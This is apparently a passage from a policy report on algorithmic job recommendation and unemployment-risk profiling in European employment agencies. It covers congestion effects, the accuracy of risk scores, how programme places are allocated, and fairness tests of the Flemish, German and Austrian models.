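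Belot, Kircher and Muller (2022), in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, therefore tested the idea again with 800 people in north-west England who had been out of work for more than five years on average. When a participant searched for an occupation, the page added up to ten others that people often move into from it or that need similar skills. The share who found a stable job and the share who reached a set level of earnings each rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, or 20–40%. But these results were significant only at the 10% level, and fell just short of that level when the researchers included about 600 eligible people who never used the site.

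In the Zurich trial, which had over 1,250 participants, neither skill-based nor experience-based suggestions had a significant overall effect on finding a job within eight months. Skill-based suggestions did help people with little experience in a previous job that had suited them badly. That is plausible, since they had the least to lose by changing occupation, but it is a result for one subgroup in a modest sample. A large French programme that combined personalised suggestions about where to look with general tips had no effect on the return to work, according to a summary by its evaluators published by AMSE, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics. The large Swedish and French trials are better guides than the British ones to what an agency can expect from a cheap tool for everyone, which is a gain of around 1% or less.

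### Congestion

Recommending a vacancy to one more person can lower the chances of everyone else who applies for it. Most matching systems ignore this effect, called congestion, because they make each person's list of recommendations separately.

Suppose 100 jobseekers with similar profiles each apply for one of 10 vacancies. Each vacancy is for one job, and each employer picks one applicant at random. Nine vacancies are well known, and the tenth is in an occupation that nobody considers until the software recommends it. Jobseekers who do not get the recommendation spread evenly over the other nine.

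| People sent to the tenth vacancy | Their chance of a job | Everyone else's chance | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9% | 9 |
| 5 | 20% | 9.5% | 10 |
| 50 | 2% | 18% | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | – | 1 |

When five people receive advice, the advice looks excellent, and a small trial would have measured only this case. When 50 receive it, those who follow it do much worse than those who never received it, although it still fills one more job than giving no advice. When 100 receive it, nine employers get no applicants.

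*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on the roughly 92,000 people receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark, who have to log in to the agency's website every week. Some saw suitable alternative occupations there, some saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, and some saw both. The researchers gave advice to a larger share of people in some regions than in others. Where the share was below 50%, the hours and earnings of those advised rose by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. Where it was above 75%, they did no better than the comparison group. Job application data showed that this was because people who had received advice were competing with one another for the same kinds of work. Belot and colleagues, describing the Danish trial in 2025, put the gain at 4–4.5%, so its size is less certain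 than the finding that it disappears when more than 75% of people get advice.

Congestion was slight in Sweden. Users without the box were 1.5% less likely to get a job at a vacancy the system recommended to others than at one it did not recommend, which reduced the overall gain only a little. The system was designed to limit congestion by leaving out any vacancy with more than 200 clicks in the past month. But only half of the users saw the box, well below the share at which the Danish gains disappeared, so the trial cannot show what would happen if everyone saw it.

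The effect of advice also depends on which occupations it recommends. The Dutch trial covered 30,129 people looking for work in 21 occupations with poor prospects, and the agency sent two-thirds of them a message naming alternatives with more vacancies per jobseeker. Belot and colleagues focused on the roughly 10,000 who had no paid work and whose occupations had long-term problems, not just a pandemic slump. After 18 months, employment was 5.2% higher among those who had received the message. Using a model of the labour market, the researchers estimated that each extra job displaced a third of a job elsewhere, and that two-thirds of the benefit would remain even if the agency advised everybody in such occupations. These estimates depend on the model, but it makes sense that moving people from crowded occupations to short-staffed ones does less harm than moving them between equally crowded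 ones.

An agency can also calculate everyone's recommendations together. Behaghel and colleagues did this for La Bonne Boîte. They set the probability of recommending each firm to each jobseeker to maximise total hires, with a penalty for sending too many people to one firm. So few people applied that the researchers could not measure precisely how much the penalty helped. A simpler method is to show jobseekers where competition is weak. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* reports that, in several experiments on an online job platform, telling users which vacancies had few or no applicants raised applications to those vacancies by 0.9% to 6.4%.

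### When the list goes to the employer

On Platsbanken, a low score means a jobseeker gets one fewer suggestion, but she can still find the advert and apply. If software uses the same kind of score to rank people for an employer, a low score can mean she doesn't get the job, even though nobody turned her down.

France Travail's MatchFT compares a vacancy with jobseekers' profiles, sends a text message proposing the job to those it rates as suitable, and gauges their interest, according to JILPT. Davies (2025) reported for Euronews that the agency announced MatchFT in February 2025 with the French company Mistral AI, along with ChatFT, a writing assistant for staff. Sopra Steria, one of the agency's suppliers, describes MatchFT's work as faster and more relevant "pre-selection" in *France Travail makes AI a new accelerator*.

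Suppose that 60 registered jobseekers could do a warehouse job. The software texts the 20 with the highest scores, eight say they are interested, and a caseworker passes four names to the employer, who is free to choose any of them. The person ranked 21st may have scored a hundredth of a point less than the person ranked 20th, and she will never know that the vacancy existed. Someone who changed her phone number or distrusts automated messages drops out at the next stage, for reasons unrelated to the work. France Travail's policy is that a human makes the final decision, partly because of worries about discrimination. This protects the people on the final list much better than the 40 who never got a text.

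Criteria that help a jobseeker in her own search can work against her when an agency ranks candidates for employers. In the French score, the lowest wage she will accept has a weight of 0.066, so her list favours jobs that pay enough. If the same score ranked candidates, asking for a decent wage would push her down the employer's list. A model trained on past hires can also learn from its own recommendations. If employers choose mostly from the people it recommends, the next round of training data will show those people getting the jobs, and the people it left out will look like poor candidates because employers had little chance to hire them.

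Shortlisting software is already common among private recruiters, and the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and labour market matching* lists it alongside CV analysis and automated interview scheduling. European law places specific duties on its developers and users. The Greek agency, DYPA, is now developing a matching tool and a digital assistant, and will have to decide whether the tool's ranking goes to jobseekers, employers or both.

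## How accurate are the scores, and do they find the people whom help would benefit?

A risk score can mislead an agency in two ways. It may be wrong about how long a person will be out of work. Even if it is right, the agency may spend its budget on people whom the help benefits little. Researchers have studied the first problem much more than the second, and their accuracy figures are easy to misread.

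### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose that 1,000 people register as unemployed and that 150 of them will still be unemployed a year later. A model correctly flags 75 of those 150 as high-risk and wrongly flags 15% of the other 850, or about 128 people.

| | Still unemployed after a year | Found work in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 128 | 203 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 722 | 797 |
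| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people whom the model classified correctly, which is 75 + 722 = 797 people, or about 80%. Sensitivity is the share of the long-term unemployed whom the model flagged, which is 75 out of 150, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged people who did stay unemployed, which is 75 out of 203, or about 37%. The other 128 flagged people are false positives, meaning that they found work in time.

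A model that flagged nobody would be right about 850 people. It would be 85% accurate and of no use to anyone.

Accuracy and precision also change with the labour market, even if the model stays the same. Suppose that in a recession 400 of the 1,000 people stay unemployed. The model still finds half of them (200) and wrongly flags 15% of the rest (90). Precision rises to 69%, while accuracy falls to 71%. We can therefore learn little from two countries' published figures about which has the better model, unless we also know how common long-term unemployment is in each and how each defines it.

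The most important accuracy measure depends on what the flag leads to. If it leads to an early meeting with a caseworker, a false positive wastes about an hour, while a missed case may leave someone waiting for months, so the agency should care mainly about sensitivity. Under the Austrian plan, a poor score would have closed off most courses, so a false positive would have done the jobseeker real harm. Error rates can also differ between groups of jobseekers in ways that an overall figure doesn't show.

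### How good the models are

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) tested a machine-learning model on German records of 274,515 jobseekers. The model predicted how many days each new spell of unemployment would last. About 15% of spells, the same share as in the example above, lasted more than a year, which is the German definition of long-term unemployment.

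The model explained about 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed (R² = 0.15). The 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells included 28% of the long-term unemployed, and the top 25% included 56%. An earlier German study by Bach and colleagues got almost the same results, 29% and 58%.

For 1,000 jobseekers, this works out as follows.

| Jobseekers examined | Long-term unemployed found by the model | Found by picking at random | Found by a perfect model |
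|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 15 | 100 |
| 250 | 84 | about 38 | 150 |

With 100 places, the model finds nearly three times as many people as a lottery would who go on to be unemployed for at least a year. But 58 of the places go to people whose unemployment would have lasted less than a year, and the model's 83% accuracy is lower than the accuracy of flagging nobody.

The American models of the 1990s were not obviously worse. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) reports a test of Kentucky's model, which predicted how much of their unemployment benefit people would use up. The people it selected drew 78.3% of the benefit available to them. People picked at random would have drawn 66.6%, and people picked with perfect foresight about 93%. The Kentucky model thus achieved a little under half of the possible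 improvement over random selection. On the same measure, the German model achieves about a third with 100 places and two-fifths with 250. The countries and the outcomes differ, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that machine learning has greatly improved these predictions.

Part of the reason is that people's lives are hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) reports low predictability across a broad range of outcomes, even with rich data on individuals over many years, and machine learning did little better than a simple procedure. In the German study, a decision tree four levels deep had an R² about 5% lower than the larger model's, which cut the share of long-term unemployed people it found by 1–8%. The tree fits on one sheet of paper, and a caseworker can follow it.

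Better records improve predictions more than more sophisticated methods do. *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment* (Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2023) reports that, in Swedish data, adding detailed administrative records to a model based on standard personal characteristics more than doubled its predictive power. The largest gain came from people's employment history before they became unemployed. Arbetsförmedlingen's first model had no such history, apart from what jobseekers entered about their experience in the occupation they wanted.

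### More places or better predictions?

An agency with some money to spare could improve its model or hire more caseworkers. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo compare the two using what they call the prediction-access ratio:

ratio = (extra share of the long-term unemployed found by adding places) ÷ (extra share found by improving the prediction)

The main test compared adding places to examine another 10% of all jobseekers with improving the prediction model enough to raise its R² by 0.1. A ratio of 2 would mean that adding the places finds twice as many additional people as improving the model. The agency should then add the places unless they cost more than twice as much as the better model.

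For the German model, the ratio was above 1 over most of the range that matters to an agency, and it was highest when the agency could examine only a few people. The exceptions were at the two extremes of accuracy. An agency that picks people at random gains a lot from a first crude model if it can examine at least a tenth of jobseekers. An agency with a nearly perfect model can also gain from a last improvement, but no employment service is close to having one. To find three-quarters of the long-term unemployed, an agency using the German model would have to examine about 40% of all jobseekers, compared with 11% if the model were perfect.

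These results depend on some generous assumptions. The researchers simulated a better model by shrinking every error in the same proportion, but real improvements are usually less even. They also treated false positives as harmless, which is reasonable if the people flagged are invited to a meeting but not if they lose services. Costs are also hard to compare, because extra caseworkers must be paid every year, while much of the cost of a model comes at the start.

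In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) sorted the data in German records that run to 2021 into five groups and added one group at a time. Most of the gain came from records of people's past dealings with the employment agency. They then assumed that obtaining each group of data cost as much as serving another 5% of jobseekers. Under that assumption, the best plan was to buy the most informative data first and spend the rest of the budget on places. The assumed cost is a guess, and an agency would have to substitute its own figure.

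The best way to spend money depends on the goal as well as the cost. The same paper includes a simulated cash-transfer programme in Ethiopia. When the researchers counted only how many poor households the programme reached, it was best to collect data and add places at the same time. When they gave more weight to the poorest households, it was best to spend most of the early money on data. The German calculations count only how many long-term unemployed people the agency finds, so they may not hold for an agency with a different aim.

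*Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared three routes into counselling in Flanders: selection by the algorithm, selection by a counsellor, and the jobseeker's own choice. The algorithm selected only a small fraction of the people studied. Counsellors appeared to know things about jobseekers' prospects that the score did not capture.

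*Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from Germany. Van den Berg and colleagues collected forecasts from jobseekers, caseworkers and machine-learning models, and found that none of the three was consistently the most informative. Combining them may work best. Even when caseworkers have useful information, they may not use it well. Rambjer found that Swedish caseworkers' overrides made the allocation worse on average. Rambjer also criticises the Flemish and German studies for judging forecasts by outcomes that the caseworkers' decisions had already influenced.

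### Outcomes that help has already changed

If the warehouse worker gets coaching, her record cannot show how she would have done without it. Her colleague's record shows how he did without coaching, but the caseworker probably left him to search alone because he looked likely to manage, so his result is a poor guide to hers. Economists call this the selective labels problem, and it affects both training a model and testing it later.

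At the Swedish agency's central offices, jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so each caseworker sees a similar mix of people. But some caseworkers leave many more of them to search alone than others do. Rambjer uses these differences to estimate how jobseekers would fare without help.

Suppose some caseworkers leave 70% of their jobseekers to search alone, and 60% of that group find work. Others leave 90% to search alone, and 54% of that group find work. Extending the line through these two points to an imaginary caseworker who helps nobody gives 51%, which estimates the average chance that jobseekers would find work without help. This estimate goes beyond the data, so it depends partly on whether the line is straight. Rambjer checks this by trying other shapes.

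Using a score can also make its accuracy harder to test, because acting on predictions changes the outcomes, so the world no longer matches the model's training data. Zezulka and Genin (2023) discuss this effect, known as performativity, in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*.

In the example with 1,000 jobseekers, suppose the agency coaches all 203 people the model flagged, and this gets 15 of the 75 among them who would otherwise have become long-term unemployed into work within the year. Only 60 of the 203 then become long-term unemployed, so measured precision falls from 37% to 30%, although the model is the same and the coaching worked.

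An agency can also make a forecast come true by acting on it. People on a long training course have less time to look for jobs, which economists call a lock-in effect. Someone who would have found work in month eleven may still be in a classroom in month twelve, so a forecast of long-term unemployment that would have been wrong will look correct.

Testing a model on people who registered before the agency began using it avoids performativity, but not the selective labels problem. The data must also be old, because outcomes take a long time to appear. To imitate a model launched at the start of 2015, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo trained theirs on unemployment spells that began in 2010 and 2011 and checked it on spells from 2012 before the final test. Such a model will miss any recent change in the labour market.

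### Need and benefit

Even a perfect forecast of the unaided outcome would not settle who should get a place on a programme. Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a place as:

value = α(1 − y0) + (1 − α)γ

Here y0 is the person's chance of finding work without the programme, so 1 − y0 is the risk of staying unemployed, a measure of need. The programme's treatment effect is γ. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the agency cares about need relative to benefit. An agency with a fixed number of places should give them to the people with the highest values.

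A programme might raise person A's chance of finding work from 20% to 25% and person B's from 50% to 65%. A needs help more, but the programme raises B's chance by three times as many percentage points.

- A's value is 0.8α + 0.05(1 − α), or 0.05 + 0.75α.
- B's value is 0.5α + 0.15(1 − α), or 0.15 + 0.35α.

The two are equal when 0.4α = 0.1, or α = 0.25. The place goes to B below that weight and to A above it.

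| Weight on need (α) | Value for A | Value for B | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.185 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.325 | A |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |

An agency that ranks people by risk alone will always choose A. If the programme helps people more the worse their prospects are, this is the right choice however much weight the agency gives to need, because need and benefit then produce the same ranking. Rambjer states the condition more strictly, as an "if and only if", but the table shows that ranking by risk can also be right when the condition fails, as long as the agency puts enough weight on need.

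In some fields, the people at highest risk are almost automatically those for whom intervention achieves the most. A judge who detains the defendants most likely to offend before trial prevents the most offences, because detention works the same way on everyone. The effect of a CV workshop varies from person to person. It may do nothing for someone with serious health problems, or for someone who would have found a job the next week anyway.

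Oddly, at α = 1 the formula would have the agency send A on a programme that does not work at all, simply because A is in need. Rambjer defends the need term by arguing that programmes can bring benefits other than a job, such as skills that are useful later. Agencies that rely on this argument should check that their programmes bring such benefits.

There is little evidence on whether people at higher risk benefit more from help. Rambjer notes that existing studies generally find larger effects for people at higher risk. But these studies compare broad groups, such as people above and below the median risk, so they cannot show whether the pattern holds around a particular cut-off.

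### An experiment in Kentucky

The early American profiling system provided one randomised test of whether people with high risk scores benefit more from help. Between October 1994 and June 1996, Kentucky gave everyone who claimed unemployment insurance and was eligible for profiling a score from 1 to 20, with high scores meaning long expected unemployment. Each local office required the people with the highest scores to attend employment services, mostly short job-search workshops, and worked down the list until its places ran out. The last score group reached often had more people than places, and a lottery then decided who in that group had to attend.

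Black and colleagues compared the 1,236 people the lotteries selected with the 745 they did not. Those selected drew benefit for about 2.2 fewer weeks, received $143 less in benefit and earned about $1,050 more over the following year. Much of the effect came before any service began. After two weeks, about 13% of the selected group had left the benefit system, compared with about 4% of the others. The departures coincided with the letter telling people they had to attend, which seems to have prompted those who could find work to do so.

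Ranking by risk is an efficient way to allocate places only if the programme helps people with high scores more. Black and colleagues divided the participants into four bands of scores and found that the programme's effect did not rise steadily with the score. Other calculations suggested that the programme did most for people who would otherwise have spent a moderate time on benefit, and very little for those who would have nearly used up their entitlement.

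This is weak evidence against ranking by risk, and it is now 30 years old. The economy was so strong that offices could serve 83% of claimants, which left few lotteries. Scores differed between the lottery groups mostly because they differed between local offices, so comparing scores partly means comparing places. The effects of an obligation that drives people off benefit may also follow quite a different pattern from those of a training course.

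### Austria's plan for the middle group

The AMS based its plan for AMAS on an assumption about who benefits from help. People with at least a 66% chance of working for three months within the next seven months counted as having high prospects, and would get little help because they were expected to find work soon anyway. People with less than a 25% chance of working for six months within the next two years counted as having low prospects, and would mainly get a cheaper external counselling service. Everyone else was in the middle group, which would receive most of the costly programmes. Eppel and colleagues describe this focus on the middle group as unique internationally, since other countries mostly use profiling to find the people at highest risk.

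The AMS believed that expensive programmes did little for the low group, but Zezulka and Genin point out that nobody had shown a forecast of long-term unemployment also measures how well a programme works.

Eppel and colleagues, from the Austrian research institute WIFO, tested this belief. They had no access to the AMS's calculations, so they rebuilt the model with slightly different cut-offs and applied it to people unemployed between 2014 and 2017. About 28% fell into the low group, 59% into the middle and 13% into the high group. The AMS was not yet using the model, so the scores could not have influenced who got help in those years. The researchers then matched each programme participant with up to four similar people who had not joined that month, and compared how many participants and how many of their matches held an unsubsidised job three years later.

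| Programme | Gain, middle group (percentage points) | Gain, low group (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training bought by the AMS | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Temporary jobs in the public and non-profit sectors | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with all similar unemployed people | 18.3 | 23.9 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with people who took an unsubsidised job | 1.0 | 0.0 |

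On the first comparison, moving 100 wage subsidies from the low group to the middle group would mean about six fewer people in work after three years, while moving 100 training places would mean about two more. For the other two programmes, the low group gained slightly more, but the differences are less than twice their standard errors and could be due to chance. *Algorithmic Profiling*, a shorter summary of the same research, concludes that there is "no systematic evidence" that programmes work less well for the low group. That wording fits the figures better than the claim by Eppel and colleagues that both job programmes clearly help the low group more.

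The wage subsidy result is hard to interpret because an employer has to offer the job first. Comparing participants with all similar unemployed people counts every subsidised job as an effect of the subsidy, while comparing them with people who found an unsubsidised job that month counts none. The true effect lies between these two estimates, and an earlier study estimated that about half of subsidised jobs would have existed anyway. If that share is the same for both groups, it would have to exceed roughly 85% for the middle group to gain more.

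A more general worry is that matching may misestimate the gains. In Kentucky, Black and colleagues tried to reproduce their experimental results with ordinary statistical comparisons and estimated earnings gains of $82 to $350 instead of about $1,000. WIFO had much richer data, including 15 years of employment history, and compared people who had been unemployed for similar lengths of time. But it could not observe motivation directly, so if caseworkers pick only the most determined people from the low group, that group's estimated gains will be too large.

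Training is also by far the biggest of the four programmes, so the one result in favour of the agency's plan covers a large part of its work. However, the comparison leaves out costs, and saving money was one of the AMS's aims. On this evidence, the plan might have improved the use of training places but worsened the use of wage subsidies, and sorting people into the same three groups for every programme cannot allow for that difference. Eppel and colleagues also found large differences in benefit within each group.

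They suggest allocating places by predicted treatment effects instead, and cite a Swiss simulation by Lechner and Smith that gives the idea some support. In the simulation, caseworkers' choices of programme led to about the same employment rate as random choices would have, while rules based on estimated effects did significantly better.

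## Do the scores treat groups of jobseekers equally?

A model that classifies 80% of jobseekers correctly may make most of its mistakes about immigrants or women over 50, and the overall accuracy figure would not show it. Whether that is unfair depends on what an agency means by equal treatment. Researchers mostly use three tests of equal treatment.

Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. If a model gives 100 women and 100 men a 50% risk of long-term unemployment, about 50 of the women and 50 of the men should become long-term unemployed.

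A model has equal false-positive rates if, among jobseekers who find work in time, it wrongly flags the same share of each group.

Fair shares are about how help is divided among groups. In the simplest version, statistical parity, the same percentage of each group gets help. Other versions give more places to groups with higher unemployment.

### Why calibration and equal false-positive rates conflict

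Suppose a model gives only two scores. A high score means a 50% risk of long-term unemployment and a low score means 10%, whichever group a person belongs to. Group A has an overall risk of 40% and group B 20%. Three-quarters of group A must then have the high score, because 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%. In group B, one quarter must have it.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A (40% risk) | Group B (20% risk) |
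|---|---|---|
| High score (flagged) | 750 | 250 |
| Flagged, but find work | 375 | 125 |
| All who find work | 600 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 375 ÷ 600 = 62.5% | 125 ÷ 800 = 15.6% |
| Long-term unemployed people the model misses | 25 of 400 | 75 of 200 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet people in group A who were going to find work are four times as likely to get a flag as their counterparts in group B. With *p* for a group's overall risk, the rate is:

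false-positive rate = [(p − 0.1) ÷ 0.4] × 0.5 ÷ (1 − p)

The part in square brackets is the share of the group that the model flags. As *p* rises, that share grows while the share who find work, 1 − *p*, shrinks, so the higher-risk group always has the higher rate. The gap disappears only if the groups have the same risk or if a high score is never wrong.

An agency could make the rates match by flagging about 188 people in group A instead of 750. But then 38% of unflagged people in group A would stay unemployed, compared with 10% in group B, so being unflagged would indicate a different level of risk in each group.

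The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both statements can be true. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, a German case study from 2021, points out that race was not among the program's inputs.

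### What a flag brings

In Flanders, a high-risk flag only led to an earlier call. If groups A and B were in Flanders, the 375 people wrongly flagged in group A would have little reason to complain. The 75 people the model missed in group B would have more reason to, because they needed an early call and did not get one.

In Austria, a poor score could limit a jobseeker's access to training. *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter from the public employment service (AMS) answering the country's Ombud for Equal Treatment, describes the agency's plans, some of which were still undecided. People with low prospects could choose between the agency's own advisers and outside counselling centres, which offered at least twice as much contact, and employers would get larger subsidies for hiring them. But a few of the most expensive programmes, including intensive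 courses for skilled trades, would require a favourable forecast from an adviser or a counselling centre. A person whom the model wrongly rated as a poor prospect might therefore miss a course that would have helped.

The letter also says that older jobseekers and refugees were over-represented in the low group. Women were over-represented in the middle group, on which the agency meant to concentrate its spending, and under-represented in the other two. So judging only by the number of places, the plan might have favoured women, even though the public argument was mostly about discrimination against them. AMS also promised to keep its separate programmes for women and older people.

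In employment services, a false-positive rate shows who bears a model's mistakes, provided one knows what a flag does to the people who get it. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that the whole debate about fair algorithms is misguided, because a model's statistical properties have only an unclear connection with what happens to people. That claim is too strong for employment services.

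### Error rates in Flanders

Sam Desiere and Ludo Struyven tested the Flemish model in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers* (*Journal of Social Policy*, 2020). They compared its mistakes with those of a simple rule-based method, and measured inequality as the ratio between groups' false-positive rates. At the model's most accurate setting, among jobseekers who found work, those of foreign origin were 2.6 times as likely as those of Belgian origin to have been labelled high-risk. Older and disabled people also had higher false-positive rates.

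The model was more accurate than the simple rule, but its mistakes were more unequal. The inequality also depended on the cut-off. When Desiere and Struyven raised the cut-off for being labelled high-risk, fewer people from minority groups got the label and the ratio fell. They therefore present the choice of cut-off as a trade-off between accuracy and equity that policymakers have to settle.

A ratio of 2.6 shows that people of foreign origin were unnecessarily flagged more often, but it does not prove that the model misjudged them. In the example above, the ratio was 4 even though every score was correct. The difference is a minor matter as long as a flag only brings an earlier call. If VDAB ever used the same scores to withhold something, the ratio would become a serious objection to that use.

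### Cut-offs in Germany

The German researchers examined which jobseekers would get help, but not which would be affected by the models' errors. They took a 2% sample of German employment records, trained several models on spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015, and tested them on 89,710 spells that began in 2016. The models had 157 inputs, which did not include sex or nationality. *When small decisions have big impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) is a later journal version of the work.

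They compared three rules for using the scores: help the 10% of jobseekers with the highest risk, the top 25%, or the middle 50%, which imitates the Austrian plan. The figures below are for their most accurate model, in percentage points.

| Who gets help | Women compared with men | Non-Germans compared with Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by risk | +3 | −6 |
| Top 25% by risk | +7 | −12 |
| Middle 50% by risk | −3 | +23 |
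| Actual long-term unemployment | +1 | −2 |

The model exaggerated small real differences between groups. Women were slightly more likely than men to become long-term unemployed, but the model put them in the top quarter of risk scores far more often than that difference justified. Non-Germans' scores clustered in the middle, so they were at a disadvantage under a rule that favours the highest risks and at an advantage under one that favours the middle. Comparing only people with a high-school diploma shrank most of the gaps but did not remove them.

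The choice of model also mattered. An ordinary logistic regression, the least accurate model, put non-Germans in the top quarter one point more often than Germans, rather than 12 points less often. Training only on 2015 data, in the hope that newer data would reflect less past discrimination, changed little.

A weakness of the nationality figures is that the records do not always show why a spell of unemployment ended. If non-Germans more often stop dealing with the agency, their recorded long-term unemployment is lower partly for that reason, and a model trained on these records will underestimate how much help they need.

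### Two tests of the Austrian model

AMS published accuracy figures for nine selected groups of jobseekers. Allhutter and colleagues report that, in these figures, between 80% and 91% of the forecasts for each group proved correct, and the results for women and men differed only slightly. This is evidence that the scores were close to calibrated. But for people with a migration background, whose records were often incomplete, AMS gave no figure for the start of a spell of unemployment, when the model would first sort them.

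The only independent test on real jobseekers, published in 2025 in a paper also called *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, gave worse results. The researchers rebuilt the young-adult version of the model from weights that AMS had published, and applied it to survey and administrative data on 678 people under 25 who registered in Vienna in 2014. They held back 30% of these people for the test.

The model was right about 67% of the young people. Of those it placed in the high-prospects group, who were to get little support, only half found work in time, compared with the 73% that AMS had reported. Among the young people who did not find work, the share wrongly given high prospects was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. The public controversy was at first about a model that marked women down, but this variant marked young women up and so might have denied them help they needed.

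Two things weaken this result. The published figures imply that the model put about 21% of the women and 2% of the men in the high group, which is only about 20 people in a test of about 200. AMS had also told the Ombud that it would place all young adults in the middle group whatever their score, because the law guarantees training to unemployed people under 25. If the agency kept to that, the error would not have disadvantaged these women, but it would still be a warning that variants of the same system can treat women very differently.

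Of the corrections the researchers tried, the one that equalised the errors best adjusted the classifications separately for women and men. It cut the gap in wrongly optimistic ratings from 19 percentage points to 4. But the share of people with a high rating who found work fell from 50% to 38%. About a third of everyone in the data found work, so a high rating then gave the agency almost no information. The researchers regard such losses as tolerable, though that is hard to accept for this method with these data.

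### Equal scores or equal outcomes?

These studies all examine predictions or the places that would be allocated using them, but jobseekers care more about whether they end up in work. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, therefore simulated how different scores would affect the gender gap in long-term unemployment.

Zezulka and Genin used records of 64,296 people who were unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003, and ran the simulation on half of them. Long-term unemployment affected 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men. They first estimated how each of six programmes would change each person's risk. They then produced ordinary risk scores and two adjusted versions. One adjustment aimed to flag women and men at similar rates (statistical parity). The other aimed to make the model equally good at identifying women and men who became long-term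 unemployed (equal opportunity). Finally, they ranked people from highest to lowest risk score, as in Flanders, and gave each person the most effective programme that still had a place.

| Scores and number of places | Women long-term unemployed | Men long-term unemployed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Ordinary scores, same places | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
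| Equal-opportunity scores, same places | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Ordinary scores, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal-opportunity scores, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The scores adjusted for fairness left women worse off than the ordinary scores did. Women in this population were at higher risk, so the ordinary scores put more of them near the front of the queue. The adjustment made women's scores more like men's, which underestimated women's risk and gave some of their places to men.

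In Zezulka and Genin's figures, the overall rate of long-term unemployment is 38.6% under all three kinds of score when the number of places is the same. This contradicts their statement that the adjusted scores also make it harder to reduce long-term unemployment overall. The adjustment moved a benefit from women to men without reducing the total. Serving people in the middle of the risk range first, as in Austria, also gave 38.6%, with a gap of 3.4 points.

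The simulation assumes that caseworkers follow the list exactly and always pick the best programme for each person. When it assigned programmes at random instead, the overall rate was 40.0% and the gap 3.6 points. It also leaves out congestion, which would probably make courses less effective if they had five times as many participants. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. When a group's higher risk is real and being flagged leads to help, scores that hide the risk will hurt that group.

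### Sex, origin, age and postcode

Anti-discrimination law protects characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin, age and disability. The German study shows that leaving them out of the model achieves little, since its gaps by sex and nationality appeared although neither was an input. Work histories differ between women and men, and a model trained on them will reflect the difference. The Flemish model left out origin but included Dutch proficiency, which can indicate origin.

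Postcodes can also indicate origin. If Arbetsförmedlingen had removed country of birth from its first model, the model would still have used the share of non-European citizens in each person's postcode. Allhutter and colleagues similarly argue that AMAS's measure of the regional labour market may stand in for a district's ethnic make-up or poverty. An agency that removed every input connected with origin would have few useful inputs left.

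Removing a characteristic can also break calibration. If a man and a woman have identical records but the woman is less likely to find work, a model that omits sex gives both the same score, which is too optimistic for her and too pessimistic for him. In Flanders she would wait longer for a call, while in Austria the same omission might have helped her by keeping her out of the low group.

AMS kept most of these characteristics in its model. In the version it published, being a woman lowered the score by 0.14 points on the model's internal scale. Care duties also lowered the score, but only for women. AMS explained that it had found a statistical effect of care duties on women's employment but not on men's. Even so, the rule gives a single father the same score as an otherwise identical man without children. The weights varied between versions. Being a woman raised the score among the long-term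 unemployed, and in the young-adult version it added 0.20 points, while care duties subtracted 1.05.

The agency defended the model as describing the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Kocher (2021), then Austria's labour minister, argued more precisely in an answer to parliament that a probability cannot discriminate and can only point to discrimination that already exists. He is right about the forecasts themselves. If employers turn women down more often, an accurate forecast for a woman will be lower. But AMS meant to use the forecasts to decide who got what support, and a rule that gives less to people whom employers treat badly adds to the harm. Allhutter and colleagues warn that such a rule can also make its own forecasts come true, because people with low scores get less support, fewer of them find work, and the next version of the model is trained on those outcomes.

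*Können Algorithmen diskriminieren?* (Fröhlich and Spiecker, 2019) argues that the law draws a similar line, because bans on discrimination apply to a decision that puts someone at a disadvantage and not to the score on its own. Using a protected characteristic is therefore easiest to defend where it brings a disadvantaged group more help. German law requires the employment service to improve women's chances in the labour market, so a German agency might deliberately keep scores that put more women in the priority group.

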